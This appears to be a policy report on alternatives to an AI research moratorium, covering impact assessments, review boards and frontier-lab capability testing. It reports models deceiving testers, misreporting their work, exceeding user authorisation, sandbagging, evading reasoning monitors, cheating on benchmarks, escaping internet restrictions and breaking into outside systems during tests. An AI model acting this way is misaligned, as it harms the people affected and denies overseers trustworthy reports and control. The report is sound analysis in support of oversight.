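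It seems to have mattered more whether someone could benefit from a breach without revealing it. Western biologists in 1974 could not, because they needed to publish, but a secret Soviet weapons programme could. He Jiankui could not become famous without revealing what he had done. A police officer who gets a suspect's name from another force benefits at once and has good reason to hide how they got it. An AI company is somewhere in between. It would expose a breach if it released a model to sell it, but it could secretly use the model inside the company to write code and design the next one.

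Public funding gave NIH a simple way to stop projects, and governments have no close equivalent for frontier AI. The nearest option is probably control of the chip supply, since a government can withhold chips even from a company it does not fund.

The halts that ended in an orderly way all had a condition that somebody could meet: agreeing on precautions at a meeting, writing a review process, or changing a website and its age checks. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill also has such a condition, since it would end once a new department had staff and rules. But meeting a condition does not necessarily make the work safe. The government that adopted the 2017 review process was satisfied with it, and a later government halted the research again.

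### How far the comparison goes

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially when the factors tend to occur together. The biology research that was paused had public funding and little commercial value, and the pauses had a clear way to end, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

The lessons also depend on which cases are chosen. These are famous examples, picked after their results were known. Adding the encryption controls of the 1990s, which the US government largely gave up, would make halts look weaker. A halt that someone broke without getting caught also looks the same as one that held. The Soviet Union hid most of Biopreparat for well over a decade after promising in a treaty to give up biological weapons, and for much of that time the treaty seemed to be working.

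Commercial pressure is the biggest difference between these earlier halts and a moratorium on AI research. When Genentech, the pioneer of commercial genetic engineering, first sold shares to the public in 1980, investors valued it at roughly half a billion dollars. In mid-2026, investors valued Anthropic at nearly 2,000 times as much, before adjusting for inflation. Italy's block interrupted a valuable AI product, but only in one country for four weeks, and OpenAI could keep training its models and selling them elsewhere. The nuclear powers faced the pressure most similar to what rival states would feel over AI, and their moratorium on testing ended with more than 50 explosions in about two months.

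## What can impact assessment do in place of a ban?

An impact assessment is a structured study, made before a decision, of who a system or project might harm and how to reduce that harm. Usually the organisation that wants to go ahead does the study itself and may proceed without changing anything, even if the study finds a serious danger. A requirement to do an assessment is much easier to enforce than a moratorium, because a company that can lawfully proceed after completing one has little reason to work in secret.

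Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed study before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. An agency must consider alternatives and answer public comments, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful option. In a 1989 case about a ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court said the Act prohibits "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones.

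The Act still has force because opponents can sue over an inadequate study, and a judge can hold up the project until the agency does it properly. In 1971 a court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission was neglecting the environment when it licensed nuclear power stations, and licensing largely stopped for more than a year while the commission changed its procedures. Between 2010 and 2018, a full study took about four and a half years on average, long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models. A duty to assess can therefore work much like a temporary halt if courts enforce it strictly. None of the AI instruments below allows that kind of lawsuit.

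### How an assessment works

Suppose a government department wants software to sort 50,000 disability benefit applications a year. The software would pick out those that officials can approve quickly and send the rest for a closer look.

The assessors first decide what to study, a step called scoping. They could look only at how accurately the software sorts, or also at whether officials will start treating everyone in the slow pile as a suspected cheat. A narrow scope can leave out the most important harm. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah, mainly for carrying crude oil, did not have to study the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. AI research does most of its harm, if any, through what other people later build with it, so an equally narrow scope would leave out nearly everything that worries supporters of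 a moratorium.

Next the assessors list the people affected, including applicants with rare conditions the software has rarely processed, and rate each harm by its severity and likelihood. If a trial shows that the software wrongly delays 2% of applications, about 1,000 people a year will wait longer than they should, and some will miss a rent payment. The assessors can rate this harm because a trial can measure how often the mistake happens, but nobody can run such a trial for a catastrophe that has never occurred. If one expert puts its chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of 1,000.

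The department then looks for ways to reduce the harm, such as having officials check a random sample of the slow pile each week. It consults disability groups, publishes the results and repeats the study once the software is in use. Consultation is much more useful before the department signs a contract than after, when it is most convenient for the department to find the software acceptable.

### Canada's questionnaire

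Canada introduced one of the first national systems of this kind in 2019. A federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make, or help officials make, decisions about members of the public. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, where each answer carries points. The last column below gives invented scores for the disability software.

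| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 75 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, or 60 points, may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose the disability project earns 59. It gets no deduction, and its result is

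95 ÷ 169 = 56%

With one more mitigation point, the result would be

(95 × 0.85) ÷ 169 = 48%

The percentage determines the impact level, which determines the safeguards. The main safeguards below are from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The current tool still uses the same four levels.

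| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | Written documentation | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head |
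| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | The Treasury Board |

The extra mitigation point would move the project from Level III to Level II, so the department would no longer need the deputy head's approval or a person to make the final decision. This gives the department a motive to find that point, and it has the opportunity because it answers the questions itself.

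If a department does not know an answer, the instructions tell it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it can make a project look safer than it is. If the department could not answer four risk questions that had each added three points, the total would fall from 95 to 83, or 49% of the maximum, and the project would drop to Level II because its managers knew less about it. The same rule would be dangerous for a frontier model, since the most important facts about such a model are often unknown.

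Canada's questionnaire is better timed, because a department should complete it when design begins, while changes are still easy to make. The department should complete it again before the system goes into use, so that the published version describes what it built. The process also includes some power to refuse, since a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. However, those ministers belong to the same government that wants to use the system.

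The Government of Canada assessed software that looks for Employment Insurance claims whose benefit would not change if recalculated. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the software 30 points and Level I on an older version of the questionnaire. Officials check some of these claims at random and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. These precautions are sensible for a system whose typical mistake is a wrong payment that someone can later correct.

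### Do departments comply?

By 2024, five years after the directive appeared, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. It is unclear whether that was most of what the directive required or a small fraction of it. The government's first register of the AI it uses, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 organisations. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of these were for internal use, and many, such as tools that summarise documents, make no decisions about anyone.

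Das and colleagues read every entry in the register. About a quarter did not specify what data the system used, and few explained how staff learned to recognise its mistakes. Some entries for systems that sort or classify cases mentioned no limitations, although such systems always make errors. Das and colleagues warn that registers like this can offer "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see a system exists but cannot use the information to challenge it. The study examined only how departments describe their systems, so the safeguards in practice may be better or worse than the entries suggest.

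Outsiders made similar complaints to the government during the directive's third review, in 2022–23, asking it to improve the quality of assessments and examine whether the existing requirements worked. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed compliance monitoring among the issues for the next review, which began in 2024. Nobody seems to have measured whether applicants now get fairer decisions.

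### The European and international versions

The EU's AI Act requires a comparable assessment, called the fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty falls on organisations that use a "high-risk" AI system, rather than on the company that built it. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the assessment before first use. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how someone can complain. They then notify a national regulator of the results but need not wait for its approval.

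These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it. The deadline for systems meant for public authorities is 2 August 2030. High-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. Because the duties haven't started, nobody can yet say how well the European assessments work. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups that opposed the changes, points out that companies now have a reason to release systems before the deadline.

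The same amendments let an organisation reuse parts of the data protection assessment that European privacy law often requires, which saves work where the two assessments overlap. EDRi worries that some organisations will refer to the older document and skip the new assessment. In its experience, most data protection assessments concentrate on data security, but an AI system can treat people unfairly without leaking data or even using personal data. The worry is reasonable, and whether organisations do this will depend partly on the questionnaire that the EU AI Office has to write.

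The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, published a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. It has four parts:

1. A first look at the context, which includes asking whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem at all.
2. Consultation with the people affected.
3. A rating of each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely it is.
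4. A plan to prevent or reduce the harms and to compensate people where prevention fails.

Users are meant to repeat the process throughout the system's life. HUDERIA puts more weight than Canada's questionnaire on talking to the people affected, and it does not reduce the answers to a single score. The lack of a score makes the result harder to manipulate by finding one extra point, but also harder for an outsider to check. HUDERIA is voluntary, though it supports a binding treaty on AI that opened for signature in September 2024. Under the treaty, governments are to consider "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI they find incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so its drafters evidently saw assessment as something to use alongside bans, and not always in place of them.

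ISO/IEC 42005, which two international standards bodies published in May 2025, advises organisations of any kind on when to assess an AI system, who should take part, how to record foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and when a use is sensitive enough to need senior approval. The standard is voluntary, but a customer or regulator could make it compulsory by writing it into a contract or a rule.

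| Instrument | Who does the study | Is it compulsory? | What the public sees | Who can refuse because of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | The department using the system | Yes, for most federal departments | The final results | A deputy head at Level III, ministers at Level IV |
| EU rights assessment | The organisation using the system | From December 2027, for some users | A summary, for most public bodies | Nobody outside the organisation |
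| HUDERIA | Whoever adopts it | No | Up to the user | Up to the user |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Whoever adopts it | No, unless a contract or rule requires it | Up to the user | The organisation's own managers |

EU regulators can act against a dangerous system under other parts of the AI Act, but a worrying assessment does not by itself stop anyone from using the system.

These instruments would also cover little of the research that a moratorium targets. Canada's directive excludes systems in test environments. The European treaty mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, and the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A company could train a far more capable model without having to do any of these assessments. The AI Act has separate rules for developers of the largest general-purpose models, but it requires a rights assessment only when someone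 wants to use a finished system.

### Making grants depend on review

Universities already review research that involves human subjects. In the United States, federal rules bar these review boards from considering the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so a project that collects no data from people usually gets no review, whatever its consequences for society. Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year.

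Researchers applying for funding from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI had to submit a short statement describing their project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and how they would address those risks. The institute first chose the projects it wanted to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read each one, rated their concern from 1 to 5, and sent comments. Researchers on the more worrying projects had to respond before receiving the money. The review board could recommend against a grant, but the institute made the final decision.

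The board reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the reviewers asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team promised to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room. Another team was working on sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. It promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper it published. That might influence other researchers, but it would not stop a company from copying the sensor without the protections.

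Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 23 replied. 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, rising to 67% among those who had to respond to the board. All respondents would go through the review again, although 37% of those who didn't have to respond to the board would do so only if required. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change, and one of them had changed the project's main research question. On 26 of the 35 small grants, reviewers raised risks that the researchers had missed, which suggests that outside reviewers are useful even when applicants take the exercise seriously.

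These results are encouraging about the process but provide little evidence that it reduces harm. The researchers themselves judged, after the fact, how the review had influenced their work, and some had applied partly because they liked the idea of it. Nobody checked whether the finished projects hurt fewer people than they would have without the review. The board approved every project, which could mean that researchers fixed the problems or that its standards were low.

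Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the board began requiring applicants to explain how they would reduce the risks they named. This small change would be easy to copy in other assessments.

The review has lasted. *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws on its organisers' five years of experience to urge the National Science Foundation, a major federal funder, to promote similar reflection. Stanford still required a one-page statement in its 2025 round of small grants, worth up to $75,000 each, according to Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*. Grants this small give the review no leverage over a frontier developer. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a review to something else their researchers compete for, such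 as new staff. In a frontier laboratory the obvious choice would be chips, but the company's managers would control both the chips and the review.

### What researchers wrote when a conference asked

The Stanford review comes before the work starts. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried asking researchers about impact after the work was done. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

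The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. Authors used words related to "positive" an average of 4.6 times and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, but the positive slant is unsurprising, since authors wanted their papers accepted and had nothing to gain by describing them as dangerous.

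In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement on broader impacts with a checklist that requires authors to answer a question about them. The completed checklist in *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to check whether research is reproducible, shows the current form. *ARA* answers "Yes" when asked whether it discusses positive and negative effects on society, and justifies the answer in two sentences.

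*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined the use of a similar checklist in 3,124 papers from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. Authors complied better with questions about reproducibility than with questions about ethics and effects on society, even though they knew the conference would publish their answers. Publishing the answers does not seem to be enough when nobody follows up on poor ones.

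People also tend to write about the risks they know how to manage. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British trial in which nanoscience researchers had to list their projects' risks when applying for a grant. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety.

Even a careful author may be unable to foresee where general research will lead. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation in 2017. An impact statement from them would probably have covered translators' jobs and mistranslated documents, not agents that break into other companies' computers. The longest impact statement at NeurIPS in 2020, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. It discussed disinformation, phishing, bias and energy use, all of which turned out to matter, but OpenAI carried on building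 larger models.

One remedy is to review research again after it is done. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that advance approval of research on people has become a "tick box" exercise for some, and that reviewers should also examine studies afterwards. For AI, a later review could compare developers' predictions with what happened, to show whose predictions deserve trust. But it would come too late if the harm is irreversible.

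### Could it cover frontier training?

A law could require an assessment before any training run above a compute threshold. The threshold would still go out of date as algorithms improved, but mistakes would matter less. If it were set too low, a small developer would have to do some paperwork, whereas a moratorium would stop the whole project. Governments would still have to find runs that nobody declared, though there would probably be fewer of them. A country could adopt the rule alone without falling far behind if the assessments took weeks rather than years.

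The contents of an assessment would be harder to get right. Developers already publish risk reports on their own models, and compulsory assessments would have the same weakness if the company that wanted to train a model also judged its danger. Even an honest assessor might not reach a clear answer, as Anthropic found when it tested its models' knowledge of biology.

Publishing the assessment would help people outside the company who have power, including legislators, investors and judges. In a lawsuit like the one in San Francisco, a formal assessment that predicted serious harm would be stronger evidence than quotations from the companies' leaders. Company lawyers would know this and press for bland wording, which would be harder to get if the assessors were independent and had access to the model and the staff.

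Parliament or Congress could also let a regulator refuse permission when an assessment was bad enough. The assessment would then be part of a licence application, like the plans developers would have to submit under the Sanders and Casar bill. A company that expected a refusal would have the same reasons to hide a run, dispute the definition or move abroad as under a moratorium.

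## Can testing decide whether a company may go ahead?

An impact assessment relies on predicting what a system will do. A developer can also test the model itself and use the results to decide whether to continue. Development continues unless a test shows a defined danger, and then stops until the safeguards are adequate. This reverses the burden of proof under a moratorium, where work waits until someone shows that it is safe. Because testing allows work to continue by default, the rules for unclear results matter a lot.

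The leading developers already do something like this through their safety frameworks. The process has six steps:

1. A threat model describes how an AI system could cause severe harm, for instance by breaking into the computers that run a power grid.
2. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model can do what the threat model describes.
3. A threshold sets the result at which stricter rules apply.
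4. Safeguards for that level reduce the danger, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests.
5. In a risk report, the developer argues in writing how much danger remains and why.
6. Someone decides whether to continue, restrict the model or stop.

An early mistake affects everything after it, since a company will not test for a danger it never thought of.

### How OpenAI cleared Astra

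Hacking is one of the main threats in OpenAI's framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

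In early August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It therefore treated an unclear result as enough reason to take precautions.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that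 gave an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

The safeguards had to deal with criminals who might misuse Astra and with the possibility that Astra would attack something on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. That still leaves a lot of room for a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give

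1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

This shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. It is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts are not independent and the company also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts. At first, only a small group of testers was to have access to Astra for advanced hacking work.

OpenAI tested whether the model would misbehave on its own by giving it extremely hard hacking tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task.

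The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the main run on 28 August, decided that the safeguards were good enough, and released Astra on 3 September. By the end of September it had again paused training on its most advanced models because an agent had got round its internet restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The August precautions were evidently not enough, though the company did stop when it found out.

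### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic began publishing risk reports with a trial version in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own and contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not quite negligible. The company's 186-page report of August 2026 raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological dangers that nobody at the company had noticed for eleven months.

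In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk is "low" because its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It adds that its monitoring and security would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment. Tests support parts of this argument, but no test measures the overall risk directly.

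METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from its models as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

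Limited ability is a poor reason for lasting confidence. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic's framework calls for a risk report every three to six months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Between two reports, time horizons would therefore grow by a factor of

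2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

A conclusion that was right when Anthropic reached it could be out of date before the next report.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's account of another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had far more access when it reviewed the August report, including interviews with researchers and test scores for unreleased models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

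According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. A threshold is a weak trigger for a halt if reviewers with inside access can't be certain whether a model has crossed it. The review also appeared 16 weeks after the date it assessed, long enough for time horizons to double.

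### The model OpenAI shelved

The clearest case of a test stopping a product came on 28 September, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

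The decision was probably expensive, because OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference and Anthropic released a new model the same day. The tests that mattered measured behaviour rather than ability, so a framework that covered only dangerous skills would have left them out.

But OpenAI stopped a release, not the research. Asianet Newsable reports that it planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Still, Jain had faulted the shelved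 model partly for how it described its work to users, so it is hard for an outsider to tell exactly what OpenAI's standard for release is.

### What a passed test can't prove

One successful attack on a hardened browser was enough to show that Astra could carry one out. If Astra had failed, the testers would have learned much less, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or another week of attempts.

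Repeating a test helps, but slowly. Suppose a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests. The highest rate of bad behaviour *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A model that passes 300 tests without misbehaving could still misbehave 1% of the time. If a million copies of it each had one chance to misbehave, up to 10,000 might do so. Even this estimate assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

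That assumption is getting weaker, because models increasingly recognise tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that the tools for measuring this are imperfect. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on it. It might do this because a person told it to, or because a poor score would make its release more likely. In a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already warned that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the company's alignment tests.

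OpenAI has the same problem. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz describes as already highly aware of tests, sometimes without showing it in its written reasoning. This makes the tempting-target result harder to interpret, because a model could score zero either because it would never attack those systems or because it recognised the test and held back. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so one of the main safeguards is becoming less reliable along with the tests.

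An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and no safe model fails. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If dangerous models can recognise the test, and it catches only 40% of them as a result, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to 6.3%. If the test catches none, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test, so the developer has learned nothing from it.

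Cheating can make even a high score hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR's measurement of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. Counting them as failures could understate what the model can do, but counting them as successes gives it credit for problems it didn't solve.

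Anthropic warned in November that smaller choices can also change test results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the testers arrange the answers (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Tests can also become too easy to measure further improvement. This has happened with Anthropic's best tests of research ability, and with ExploitBench for Astra.

### Danger before release

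A company can use a model long before the public does. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. The delay kept a powerful hacking tool from the public for about four months, but a test at the time of release would have come too late to prevent an accident inside the company during those months.

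OpenAI's framework covers this period, and OpenAI says that Astra and similar models must now pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than testing each model at public release. That seems right, but such assessments depend on the company's own records. Anthropic told investors in October that its monitoring does not cover every internal use of its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

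The tests can themselves cause harm. When testers measure a model's hacking ability, they normally switch off its safeguards to see what it can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during such tests. An outside contractor had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. IBTimes UK reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then collected someone's personal information.

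One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, having missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In one case, a model tried to put malicious code into a public software project.

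Anthropic has temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. This is a sensible precaution, but a model without internet access may more easily detect that it is being tested.

### Who makes the decision

The developer decides whether its test results allow it to go ahead. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic insisted that its precautions were strong enough to make a slowdown unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Agents from both companies had broken into outside systems during tests. Each company judged the evidence about its own models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

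Anthropic's framework gives senior executives, the board and the trust that elects most of the board a chance to veto major advances. But the company can change the framework whenever it likes, as it did when it dropped its promise to pause. It also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between risk reports. Such changes can be justified, because a threshold written before a model exists may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But if a company moves a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or making an excuse to go ahead.

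Putting frameworks into law may not solve this. Anthropic wrote a second framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised it as weaker than the original and said it contained nothing binding about internal use. Amodei defended both the second framework and the changes to the first as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz expects that a requirement for risk reports will be easy to evade for companies that want to, because nobody has worked out who would judge whether a report is good enough.

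Companies currently have a say in what outside reviewers publish about them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. For the November review, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but the public still could not see what was removed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to speed up. His concern is reasonable, but withholding the details means the public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

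*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR shares a building with some AI company staff and has social ties to others that would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. It also has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. The objection about closeness looks weaker since October, when METR published a harsh review that Anthropic could have blocked. The objection about authority still holds, because METR could call the report it reviewed inadequate but could not make Anthropic do anything about it. Both companies have since promised evaluators deeper access, which would let METR see more but not stop a training run.

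David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned this autumn. In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and that fixing this means looking beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture.

### Why a test may still beat a fixed line

Despite these faults, a test can distinguish between models that a compute limit would treat alike. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra probably used similar amounts of training compute, but one passed OpenAI's alignment tests and the other failed. Miotti and Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed a training run of Astra's estimated size. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have prohibited it, along with every harmless model of that size.

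Progress in algorithms is also less of a problem for testing. If a small model becomes able to attack a power grid, a good test can detect this even if training the model took little computing. Test results can justify either giving people access to a model or withholding it. Amodei wrote that many companies used the months before Mythos's general release to secure their systems. They could not have used Mythos to do this if a law had prevented Anthropic from building it.

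A company also has little reason to cheat on a test it expects to pass. If it expects to fail, it does have a reason to cheat, as it would with a licence, and in this case it may also control the test.

Supporters of a moratorium have a strong reply: the test comes after someone has built the dangerous system. This may be acceptable for a model that helps criminals write malware, because the developer can withhold the model while working on safeguards. But if the system were a superintelligence that could escape during the test, testing would come too late. Testing partly trained models would give earlier warning, but only if dangerous abilities appeared gradually enough for someone to notice them.

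A law could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test and the test results to decide which may continue. It could also require developers to treat an unclear result as a sign of danger, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Anthropic's biology tests could not show whether the risk was high or low, so under this rule the company would have had to stop until it could show that its safeguards were good enough.

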